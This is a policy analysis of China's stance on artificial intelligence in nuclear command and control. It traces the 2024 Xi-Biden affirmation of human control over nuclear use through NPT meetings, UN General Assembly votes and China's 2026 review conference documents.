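# China's position on artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

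## Background: nuclear command, the NPT and China's nuclear policy

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications by which a state's leaders learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on their orders. China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and is one of the five nuclear-weapon States recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), along with France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China's most specific statement on artificial intelligence (AI) in this system came in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is one step in a longer process, and AI used in any of the other steps can influence it.

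### The chain of command and where AI could enter

The nuclear command process begins with sensors, followed by warning assessment, advice to leaders, the decision, transmission of the order and launch. The sensors include satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track missiles in flight. AI can combine data from several sensors and identify objects in it. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, dates Chinese work of this kind to at least 2015, when the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation began using deep learning to recognize targets and combine radar data.

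Officers must then judge whether the signal is an attack. Software could sort false alarms from real ones faster than staff can, which would leave leaders more time. Some Chinese experts see this as an opportunity, according to a 2025 survey of their writings by Alex Lewis Richter for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation. Other experts in the survey are worried because there is little data on nuclear attack for a model to learn from, and because an adversary who knew how the model weighed evidence could mislead it by choosing what to show it and what to hide.

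At the next stage, advisers present options to the leader. AI could draft those options or summarise the intelligence behind them, and its influence may be hard to trace. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, worries that the output of language models analysts use for non-nuclear work can pass unlabelled into broader assessments and then into nuclear planning. Shanahan adds that people trust machines too readily under stress and time pressure, a tendency known as automation bias.

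The next step is the decision to launch. A state could in principle let a machine launch on a given warning, but that would go against the November 2024 affirmation. The affirmation does not cover the other steps. The order travels over communication networks, where AI could detect intrusions or help an attacker make them. Finally, crews launch the missile, and AI may help guide it. Saalman considers the DF-26 intermediate-range missile and China's hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets, strong candidates for such guidance, though part of her case rests on what AI could add to these weapons and not on proof that China has installed it.

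Every nuclear-armed state keeps its command systems secret, so outsiders can only estimate how far any state has integrated AI into them. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought it was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), go further and say that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many nuclear command systems. They assume that it is used mostly for support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulation and routine monitoring.

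### How the NPT review process works

The NPT has been in force since 1970, and its parties normally hold a review conference every five years. In the years before each conference, a preparatory committee usually holds three sessions, where governments state their positions and discuss what the conference should take up. Governments also submit documents, including national reports, which are their own accounts of how they have carried out the treaty. In 2013 the five nuclear-weapon States agreed to use common headings for their reports, covering disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

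A working paper, by contrast, usually argues for a proposal. China submitted one to the 2024 preparatory session in favour of a treaty or political statement on mutual no first use, and another in favour of a legal guarantee that nuclear-weapon States will not attack states without nuclear weapons. A government can submit either kind of document without the other parties' consent, and neither binds them.

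At the conference, delegates divide most of the detailed work among three main committees, roughly one for each of the treaty's three subjects. The committees negotiate passages of text, and the conference president tries to assemble them into an acceptable final document. By long practice the parties adopt this document by consensus, so a single party can block it. A national report needs no such consensus, so a state can affirm a principle in its own report and still refuse to let the conference turn it into a common undertaking with reporting duties.

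### What China declares

China set out its current nuclear policy in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the national report its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in April 2026 for the eleventh review conference. The central pledge is no first use, a promise that China will never be the side that starts a nuclear exchange, whatever the situation. China has made that pledge since 1964 and describes itself as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states to do so. It also promises, without conditions, that it will neither launch nor threaten a nuclear attack on states that have no nuclear weapons or on regions where a treaty bans them.

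Foreign analysts disagree about how far China's no-first-use pledge would hold. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. These analysts nevertheless find little evidence that the government has departed from its pledge.

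China also says that it keeps its nuclear force at "the minimum level required for national security", but it has never said how large that is. The Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, and estimates are now about three times as high, so the phrase sets no apparent limit. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), some international experts see the growth as a response to US missile defence and precision weapons, while others attribute it to revisionist aims.

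Paragraphs 12 and 13 of the national report come closest to the subject of AI. In paragraph 12, China says it is improving strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid response and the survivability of its forces in order to preserve its ability to deter an attack and strike back. Paragraph 13 describes command as "highly centralized", with orders coming from the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body, chaired by Xi. Forces keep a "moderate" level of alert in normal times. Under nuclear threat, the Commission orders a higher alert level and preparations for a counterstrike, and China retaliates if it is attacked.

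Neither paragraph mentions AI. AI could contribute to all of the improvements in early warning, command and rapid response, but China has not said whether it does. Elsewhere, the report repeats the November 2024 sentence on human control.

Saalman, drawing on a study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, writes that nuclear orders most likely pass directly from the Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages of alert. In the first four, units move from day-to-day readiness to a point where designated base commanders may launch, but only after receiving a formal order from the Commission. A preparatory order then gives the timing and sends mobile launchers to their sites, and the formal order authorises use. China stores most of its warheads away from the missiles, so personnel have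 to install them before launch.

That arrangement assumes China would have time to respond, but the Pentagon believes the country is moving towards what Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch after detecting an incoming attack but before the warheads landed. Chinese forces have rehearsed something similar. In an exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would hit it in five minutes, and its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of the usual evacuation. The published account did not specify whether the unit's role was nuclear or conventional. Kristensen and colleagues caution that such drills, and the new silos and satellites, could equally serve to disperse forces and launch quickly in a crisis without a formal change of posture. If China adopted launch on warning, its leaders would decide on sensor data alone,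 and any AI in the first two links of the chain would matter much more.

### Warhead numbers

Published figures for nuclear arsenals often mix different categories of warheads. A country's military stockpile is all the warheads available to its armed forces, including those in storage. Deployed warheads are the ones in the stockpile that are on missiles or at bomber bases. Some totals also include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which are not part of the stockpile.

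| State | Military stockpile, 2026 | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 620 | perhaps up to 34 |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,770 |
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,770 |

The Chinese stockpile figure is an estimate by Kristensen and colleagues, and the deployed figure is SIPRI's upper estimate for January 2026. SIPRI's figure is based partly on US assessments that China may load warheads onto some mobile missiles during exercises and on private remarks by US officials about a submarine on patrol. The American figures come from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). The Russian stockpile figure comes from Kristensen and Korda's *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), and the deployed figure is an estimate cited in ExchangeMonitor's *Russia maintains largest nuclear weapons stockpile, report says* (2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear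 risks* gives the United States and Russia more than 5,000 warheads each, apparently including retired ones.

China's stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one and a seventh the size of the Russian one. The gap in deployed warheads is roughly fifty to one, even on SIPRI's upper estimate. It may narrow, as the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. However, Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce even the current estimate only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to new silos, and they have not been able to observe those silos being loaded.

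### Why a smaller force may depend on secrecy

A state that pledges not to use nuclear weapons first has to plan for retaliating after a nuclear attack. Its deterrent consists of the forces it would have left, and an adversary considering a first strike will try to estimate what would survive.

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker destroys every launcher it finds. If the attacker finds 60, 40 survive. If it finds 95, five survive, and missile defences may stop some of the missiles those five fire. At the same rate of discovery, a state with 1,000 launchers would still have 50 left. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why concealment matters more to a smaller force, which doesn't have enough launchers to make up for those an attacker finds.

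China therefore has an interest in withholding anything that would help an attacker find its nuclear forces. This obviously includes their locations, but numbers matter too, since an attacker who knows how many launchers exist also knows how many it has missed. An attacker who cannot tell which of China's roughly 320 new desert silos hold missiles must plan to hit them all. Details of the command system would show which headquarters and communication links to attack first. The same reasoning applies to AI, because an adversary that knew which signals a warning model relied on would have a better idea of how to deceive it.

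An adversary's AI also threatens secrecy. Shanahan describes systems that could reliably locate mobile launchers or submerged submarines, the forces on which retaliation most depends. A state that fears such systems will lose confidence in its ability to strike back and place more value on whatever it can still hide. It may also feel pressure to use its weapons early in a crisis.

This argument has limits. Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because China's tunnels are dispersed across vast mountainous areas. They also note that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less anxious about survival. Secrecy carries its own risk, since rivals who cannot see a force may plan for the worst. A government could keep its launchers hidden and still disclose which decisions it reserves for humans. In NPT meetings,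 China bases its formal objections to transparency obligations only partly on concern for the security of its forces.

### What Chinese military researchers write about AI

Chinese researchers warn that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article summarises a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, which Chris Buckley of the New York Times published on 23 November 2026 and supplemented with interviews with experts and former US officials. Two authors from the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making process from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

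That would be a ten- to twentyfold reduction. It is a projection of what AI might make possible, not a measurement of any American system. The prospect would still trouble a Chinese planner, because a sighting of a mobile launcher is useful only until the launcher moves, and an opponent that decides faster can act on more of its sightings.

*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) also describes Chinese concern that AI-enabled surveillance could expose land- and sea-based launch facilities to precision attack, and that better tracking could help US missile defences intercept any missiles that survived. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, which Saalman discusses, argued that AI could be destabilising without being able to destroy a retaliatory force, because weakening the credibility of retaliation is enough. The report suggested hardening silos and deceiving or attacking enemy sensors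 in response. It also suggested that AI might steady relations between distrustful nuclear powers by giving leaders more credible information.

Some Chinese experts doubt the threat. Richter cites 2020 work arguing that conventionally armed drones cannot destroy reinforced silos, and that oceans and mountain caves are too large or remote for autonomous vehicles to search effectively.

China is pursuing many of the capabilities its researchers fear. Yuan finds Chinese interest in AI for early warning, command and control, decision-making and autonomous weapons, in both the conventional and nuclear domains. Saalman cites reported work at the Air Force Early Warning Academy on predicting the paths of hypersonic gliders, and Stanciuc reports that China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences. This evidence does not show that AI has a role in China's nuclear launch decisions.

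Researchers' papers are not government policy either, even when the researchers work for a military academy. The papers may later inform policy, or the leadership may reject what they propose. Richter, whose survey depends on such papers, concedes that they have limited predictive power while Beijing says so little about its plans. Such papers have also been overinterpreted before. An earlier New York Times article drew on dozens of military reports and studies to suggest a possible "major shift" in Chinese nuclear doctrine. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*, analysts who checked the Chinese sources found little evidence of such a shift.

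## From the 2022 review conference to the November 2024 affirmation

### A Western pledge that China did not join

France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed in writing to human control over nuclear use more than two years before Xi and Biden affirmed it. On 29 July 2022, three days before the NPT review conference opened in New York, they submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use, and described this as long-standing policy. The paper does not mention AI, but its wording is broad. "Informing" covers the warning and advice that reach a leader before a decision, and "executing" covers what happens to the order afterwards.

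China made no matching pledge. A week later, its ambassador's *Statement by H.E. Amb. LI Song on Nuclear Disarmament* (Li, 2022) opened by accusing the United States of "seeking absolute strategic advantage" and stirring up confrontation between blocs. In Lima, China endorsed human control over nuclear use for the first time, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (MPR News, 2024).

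The rest of the Western paper may partly explain the delay. In it, the three governments condemned Russia's war against Ukraine, committed themselves to openness about nuclear doctrine, budgets and modernisation plans, and urged other states to do the same. China rejects common transparency obligations, so it would have had trouble endorsing the whole paper even if it did not object to the sentence on human control. It could still have made the pledge separately. The United States was itself inconsistent about the wording. Shanahan notes that the original draft of a State Department declaration on military AI contained the same language, but that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

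The next review cycle began in Vienna in August 2023 with the first session of the preparatory committee. China submitted three papers, which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee* (2023). Two concerned the Australian nuclear submarine programme and the release of water from the Fukushima power plant. In the third, the *Working Paper on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), China's Foreign Ministry proposed ten areas for dialogue, the ninth of which was "security challenges brought by emerging technologies". China wanted governments to discuss how military uses of these technologies affect strategic stability, and to make international rules through the United Nations.

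AI presumably belongs under that heading, but the paper does not mention it, and none of the ten points concerns whether a human or a machine decides on nuclear use. The closest point is a request that nuclear-weapon States lower their alert levels and avoid accidental or unauthorised launches. Lower alert levels would give officers more time to check a computer's warning, but China did not make that connection. Its proposals on strategic stability dealt with missile defence, missiles stationed abroad and weapons in space.

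The same paper argued that there are "no universally applicable measures to reduce nuclear risks" because the nuclear-weapon States differ so much in their forces, policies and security. Cooperation should therefore be voluntary and rest on consensus. China used this argument for the rest of the cycle. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, applied it to disclosure in his *Statement by Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (2023). He told the session that requiring the same transparency from countries with very different arsenals was "not in line with the logic of history and reality". He did not mention AI or emerging technologies.

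### The US request and the talks of 2024

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the US State Department, urged China and Russia to match the Western commitment and said this would be "very welcome in a P5 context", as Torode (2024) reported in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nuclear weapons*. The Chinese defence ministry did not immediately respond. In the remarks that Fox News quoted, Dean described the commitment more narrowly than the 2022 paper had, saying that a human being would make the decision and that the United States would never defer it to AI.

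China already had other American proposals to consider. In November 2023 the two governments held their first dialogue on nuclear issues since 2018. US officials suggested notification of missile launches, a crisis hotline and steps to avoid incidents in space, but SIPRI records no concrete outcome from the meeting. In May 2024 the US under secretary of state Bonnie Jenkins told senators that China had given no "substantive response" and had declined a further meeting, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024).

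Talks on AI moved faster. Chinese and American delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first bilateral dialogue on the subject. A US spokesperson would not confirm beforehand that nuclear command and control would be a priority. The American summary, which Liang and Kuramitsu cite, covered each side's approach to AI safety and US concern about Chinese "misuse" of the technology. The Chinese delegation criticised US restrictions on exports of computer hardware. Even so, both governments later described their dialogue on AI as "candid and constructive" in the readouts from Lima.

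On 17 July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China would hold off on a new round of nuclear arms control consultations with the United States. He said repeated US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024), but that China remained ready to communicate on arms control on the basis of mutual respect (Asia News Network, *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US*, 2024). Kulacki, in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024), suspected that Taiwan was not the only reason and pointed to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks.

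The preparatory committee met in Geneva the following week. China's paper on mutual no first use, the *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), contains draft elements for a treaty among the five nuclear-weapon States. The treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, but a state could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The draft does not provide for inspections or data exchange.

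Sun called China's stable nuclear policy "the most meaningful transparency" in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (2024). He argued in *Remarks on Nuclear Disarmament by Sun Xiaobo* (2024) that transparency has "no universal template" and that openness about policy matters more than openness about capability. On this view, a state that publishes its warhead numbers while modernising its forces and keeping the option of first use is making a threat.

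The sharpest remarks came at a side event on 29 July. In *Remarks by Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Side Event "Nuclear Risk Reduction"*, Shen (2024) accepted that "guardrails" and crisis management had some importance, but argued that "preventing crises should take precedence over managing crises". He objected to governments that, in his view, provoke confrontation and then ask for guardrails to contain it. He added that the parties concerned should negotiate specific measures voluntarily.

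AI is absent from the no-first-use paper, from both of Sun's speeches and from Shen's remarks. China did raise military AI elsewhere that October, when its Foreign Ministry warned, in a statement on conventional arms, of a high risk that technologies such as AI would be misused or "even weaponized". But less than four months before Lima, with the American request pending, Chinese diplomats had spoken at length at an NPT session on nuclear risk without discussing AI.

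### The Lima readouts

Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The White House's account (2024) has three sentences on what the leaders agreed about AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account has four in its English version, but they cover less. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) presents the two together.

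| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral talks on AI | "candid and constructive dialogue" | The same phrase |
| UN resolutions on AI | Each side co-sponsored the other's | The same |
| AI risk and safety | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | No equivalent |
| Cooperation | Improve it and "promote AI for good for all" | "Enhance" it and "promote AI for good and for all" |
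| Nuclear use | Leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision" | Leaders "stressed" the same need |
| Military AI | Weigh the risks and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | No equivalent |

The two texts match almost word for word on nuclear weapons. The largest difference is that China's text omits the sentence on prudence in military AI. China had said similar things elsewhere, so the omission does not prove that it disagreed. But the sentence on nuclear weapons is the only one on military uses of AI that both governments published after the Lima meeting. They returned to military AI at the summits of 2026.

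Neither version mentions AI in the nuclear sentence; the link comes from the sentences around it. The link is closer in the Chinese-language account by Han and Yang, reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, which puts the nuclear clause at the end of a long sentence about AI governance. A brief English item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), makes the link explicit by describing "human control, instead of AI," over the decision. Placing the nuclear sentence within a discussion of AI probably made agreement easier. China had suspended consultations on arms control but could still praise its dialogue on AI, and it presented the nuclear sentence as a result of that dialogue.

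Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*. He called human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start" for two nuclear powers that were also leaders in AI.

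### What the sentence covers

Three hypothetical cases show how far the affirmation extends. In the first, software classifies data from early-warning satellites as showing an attack and sends the launch units a valid order without any leader taking part. That violates the affirmation on any reasonable reading. The case is harder to judge if a leader switches the system on during a crisis and it launches hours later, once certain conditions are met. The government concerned could argue that a human made the decision in advance. Others could answer that nobody was in control at the moment of use, and the affirmation's wording does not settle the argument.

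Now suppose the software only classifies a warning. It labels a group of signals, with high confidence, as missiles heading for the country's silos. Officers pass this on, and the leader, with a few minutes to act, orders retaliation. The affirmation permits this because a human made the decision, even if the classification was wrong and nobody checked it. The 2022 Western pledge would not forbid the software, but it would require a person to keep control of the classification as well, because that step is critical to informing the decision.

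The third system ranks possible responses and shows the leader the best three, having discarded a fourth, which was to wait. The leader picks the first. A human has again made the decision, and since neither readout defines "control", a government could claim to have kept its word. One could argue that a hurried choice from a filtered list isn't real control, which requires a leader to know the alternatives and have time to reject the machine's advice. As a more practical safeguard for the United States, Shanahan proposes requiring anyone who prepares assessments that support nuclear options to disclose any use of generative AI.

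The United States had already adopted a stricter rule for itself. A framework published on 24 October 2024 bars US agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision to start or end nuclear use. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that agencies cannot obtain a waiver. Three weeks later, Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence that covers only the decision itself. The narrower wording may have been all that China would accept, or all that Washington thought sensible to seek at first.

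The affirmation has no legal force, and the readouts describe no way to verify it. Verification would be hard to add because inspectors would need access to the software and procedures of a secret command system, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left.

### How analysts judged it

The most hopeful reading for the NPT process is that the Lima affirmation gave the five nuclear-weapon States wording they could adopt together. Dean had asked for the Chinese statement with all five in mind. After Lima, four of them had endorsed some form of human control, and the fifth, Russia, had not taken part in the meeting. Shanahan sees a growing international consensus and wants the leaders of all nuclear-weapon states to publicly support human control. The five have adopted bilateral wording before. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot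 be won and must never be fought, and the leaders of the five jointly issued the same words in January 2022.

Some Chinese expert opinion favours this route in principle. A Chinese perspective published by the European Leadership Network, a London-based security policy group, ranks political statements of restraint and reassurance as the most urgent steps for reducing nuclear risk, whether states make them alone, in pairs or as a group of five. It also argues that geopolitics should never hold up the P5 process. The Lima sentence fits this general case for political statements. China could also act on this approach, since Sun had announced in July that China was about to become coordinator of the five.

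China's objection to universal measures need not prevent a common pledge by the five nuclear-weapon states. Under its own no-first-use proposal, all five would make the same promise, so Beijing can accept a common pledge when the content suits it and no reporting duties follow. Agreeing on the wording would be harder. France, the United Kingdom and the United States would be promising less than they did in 2022 if the five adopted the Lima sentence, but if those three insisted on the 2022 wording, China and Russia would have to accept human control over warning and advice too.

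Other analysts doubt that the sentence changed much. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a machine-ordered launch, but still have made no formal commitment to renounce it. It argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on how armed forces build the technology into training, doctrine and routine. Shanahan, despite his support, agrees that automated launch authority is the easy part. Sullivan's own explanation also supports this doubt, since a promise not to do what neither side was about to do requires little of either.

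China most likely delayed for political reasons. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites earlier reports that the United States had been pressing a reluctant China to agree. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the result "a big victory" for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. China gave up no known military option in Lima, but it granted Washington's public request at a time when China was refusing to discuss arms control. The affirmation is therefore better evidence of China's willingness to deal with Washington than of any change in its nuclear forces.

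The Lowy Institute also gives the main reasons for treating Lima as a bilateral gesture. It notes that the Chinese readout left the nuclear line to the last sentence of its main body, which may reflect Beijing's reluctance, and that Sullivan described the agreement as a starting point that military channels would have to develop. The line's position is weak evidence, because it belonged to the paragraph on AI, which happened to come last. Sullivan's remark is stronger evidence. The follow-up he had in mind was between two militaries, and neither readout mentions the NPT or the five nuclear-weapon States.

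The timing was also poor, because Biden had only two months left in office. In September 2025, Shanahan still thought it uncertain whether Biden's successors would follow through. China did bring the sentence into the NPT process on its own, when its Foreign Ministry repeated it in the national report of April 2026.

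## China at the NPT and the United Nations, 2025 to May 2026

### The year as P5 coordinator

China coordinated the P5 process, the regular consultation among the five nuclear-weapon States, from August 2024 to August 2025. In December 2024, a few weeks after Lima, it convened experts from the five states in Dubai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that they spoke openly about nuclear policy and strategic risks and found the discussion helpful for avoiding miscalculation. The ministry does not mention AI in its account of the meeting, nor does it list a joint statement on human control among the year's results.

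At the last session of the preparatory committee, in spring 2025, several governments wanted to treat risk reduction and transparency as intermediate steps towards disarmament. Sun (2025), in *Statement on Nuclear Disarmament by Sun Xiaobo*, was willing to discuss both but said they "cannot become the core of the current review cycle" or replace disarmament itself. He again proposed a treaty or political statement on mutual no first use, and told the United States and the European Union to respond immediately if they sincerely wanted to reduce nuclear risks. He did not mention AI.

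China's arms control white paper of November 2025, its fourth since 1995, mentions AI. China's Foreign Ministry lists AI with outer space and cyberspace as an emerging field that needs "security governance". In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang writes that these fields fall outside the scope of the NPT, although they strongly affect nuclear risk. If officials share that view, it would help explain why Chinese diplomats usually discuss AI and nuclear weapons in separate meetings.

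### The General Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command

In autumn 2025 Mexico combined the two subjects in a draft resolution for the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. This is broader than the Lima affirmation, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon States to publish policies that put this control into practice, and to inform relevant forums about them voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". In the preamble it took note of the Lima affirmation and urged other states to make similar declarations.

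The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that China abstained while France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. China withheld its support even though the resolution cited China's own affirmation as an example.

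China's delegate had explained the abstention in the committee on 31 October. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said that China favoured "people-centered military AI" and had always kept its nuclear weapons safe and controllable. He found parts of the draft commendable, but thought that some paragraphs overemphasized the risks of military AI and touched on "sensitive issues such as nuclear command control and communication systems" without addressing the concerns of nuclear-weapon States. He did not repeat the Lima sentence.

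RSIS considers China's reasoning similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon States. This is true of China's complaint that the draft was unbalanced. France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, objected that the draft neglected the benefits of AI. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that even Switzerland, which voted in favour, wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. China's other objection, that the subject was sensitive, was closer to that of Pakistan, which pointed out that states differ in how much they disclose about their command systems. But Pakistan and India stated plainly that only humans should decide on nuclear use, and the three Western governments repeated their 2022 pledge.

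The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs, and China abstained on both. One concerns technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunction, intrusion and automation bias. The other puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no separate vote on the paragraph demanding human control, so there is no record of how China would have voted on that principle alone.

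China was more comfortable with a general discussion of military AI. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on the subject by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China is not among the states the United Nations lists as opposing it or abstaining. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

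### China's documents for the 2026 review conference

China published its national report on 21 April 2026, six days before the review conference opened in New York. Sun spoke in the general debate on 29 April. The next day the Foreign Ministry posted China's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), with 25 points it wanted the conference to adopt. The *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), on disarmament, followed in early May.

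| Document | Human control over nuclear use | Transparency and risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| National report | Repeats the November 2024 affirmation | Transparency should grow on an "incremental and voluntary basis" |
| General debate statement | Not mentioned | "No interest" in the dialogue proposed by the United States |
| Working paper | Not mentioned | "No universally applicable" measures |
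| Main Committee I statement | Not mentioned | No "one size fits all answer" on transparency |

The affirmation is in paragraph 33 of China's national report, in the section on transparency and confidence-building. China lists it after two joint statements with Russia, as an example of its work with "countries concerned" on strategic stability. It does not invite other states to join the affirmation.

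Paragraph 33 includes passages that China's Lima readout left out, on AI risks and safety and on prudence in military AI. Only the White House had published them at the time. China had now endorsed them in its own official report, so it is less likely that it left them out of the readout because it disagreed with them.

AI is also absent from Shen (2026), *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, delivered to the committee on non-proliferation on 4 May, and from *Stance on Nuclear Disarmament and the NPT Review Conference* (2026) by CPAPD, a Chinese peace organisation that closely follows the official line. Chinese delegates may have raised AI in the closed negotiations, but the working paper is the clearest guide to what China wanted from the conference, and its 25 points did not include human control.

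### The case against common obligations

In 2026, China's main argument was still that the five nuclear-weapon States differ too much for common rules, as it had argued since 2023. In the national report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds that releasing some states' sensitive information can harm non-proliferation and nuclear security, and that "inappropriate transparency" can undermine strategic stability. This is consistent with the view that a smaller force depends more on concealment, although the ministry does not say so explicitly.

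China also argues that the United States and Russia should make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts before the other three nuclear-weapon states join in. Sun said in 2025 that two countries held 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons and should take the lead in reducing them. China's national report rejects three-way disarmament talks at this stage as unfair, unreasonable and unrealistic.

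According to Jiang, China sees some states' readiness to contemplate nuclear war, and their pursuit of superiority, as the root cause of nuclear risk. In his account, risk-reduction measures can help, but they cannot replace agreement among the major powers that each is vulnerable to the others.

In the working paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked the conference to "stress" that no transparency or risk-reduction measure is universally applicable. If the conference had adopted this language in a consensus document, any state resisting a new reporting requirement could have cited it as a common position.

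The argument from difference is strongest against rules on warhead numbers or inspections, which could expose more of a small force than of a large one. It is weaker against launch notification, because China has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009 despite Russia's much larger arsenal. The two countries extended that agreement by ten years in 2020. China also notified the United States and other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. China evidently accepts some notification measures when it can choose the partner and the terms.

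China is also more willing to propose duties for other states than for itself. In both the working paper and the Main Committee I statement, it asked non-nuclear-weapon states that host an ally's nuclear weapons or help to deliver them under nuclear-sharing arrangements to accept transparency responsibilities of their own.

### The dispute over China's build-up

At the conference, the United States proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability and arms control. Sun said China had "no interest" in the proposal and called it an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others, although Russia's military stockpile is larger by current estimates. France, the United Kingdom and the United States still urged all five states to join such talks on 21 May. After the conference, Russia also rejected the idea, saying the conditions for a serious dialogue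 did not exist, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

The United States objects to both the speed and the secrecy of China's nuclear expansion. In November 2025 the US delegate told the First Committee that China was carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War, "with no end in sight". France, the United Kingdom and the United States had also complained that one nuclear-weapon State, clearly China, had not declared a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the US official Christopher Yeaw repeated at the conference an allegation that China had conducted a prohibited nuclear test in 2020. China maintains that it has observed its moratorium on testing.

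Criticism of the build-up also comes from outside Western governments. In *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Sethi and Samudra (2026) estimate that China has added roughly 100 warheads a year since 2023, as part of a wider complaint that all five nuclear-weapon States are modernising or expanding their forces. In the First Committee, New Zealand similarly objected to a resolution that singled out "opaque" expansion, and wanted the Assembly to express concern about all expansion.

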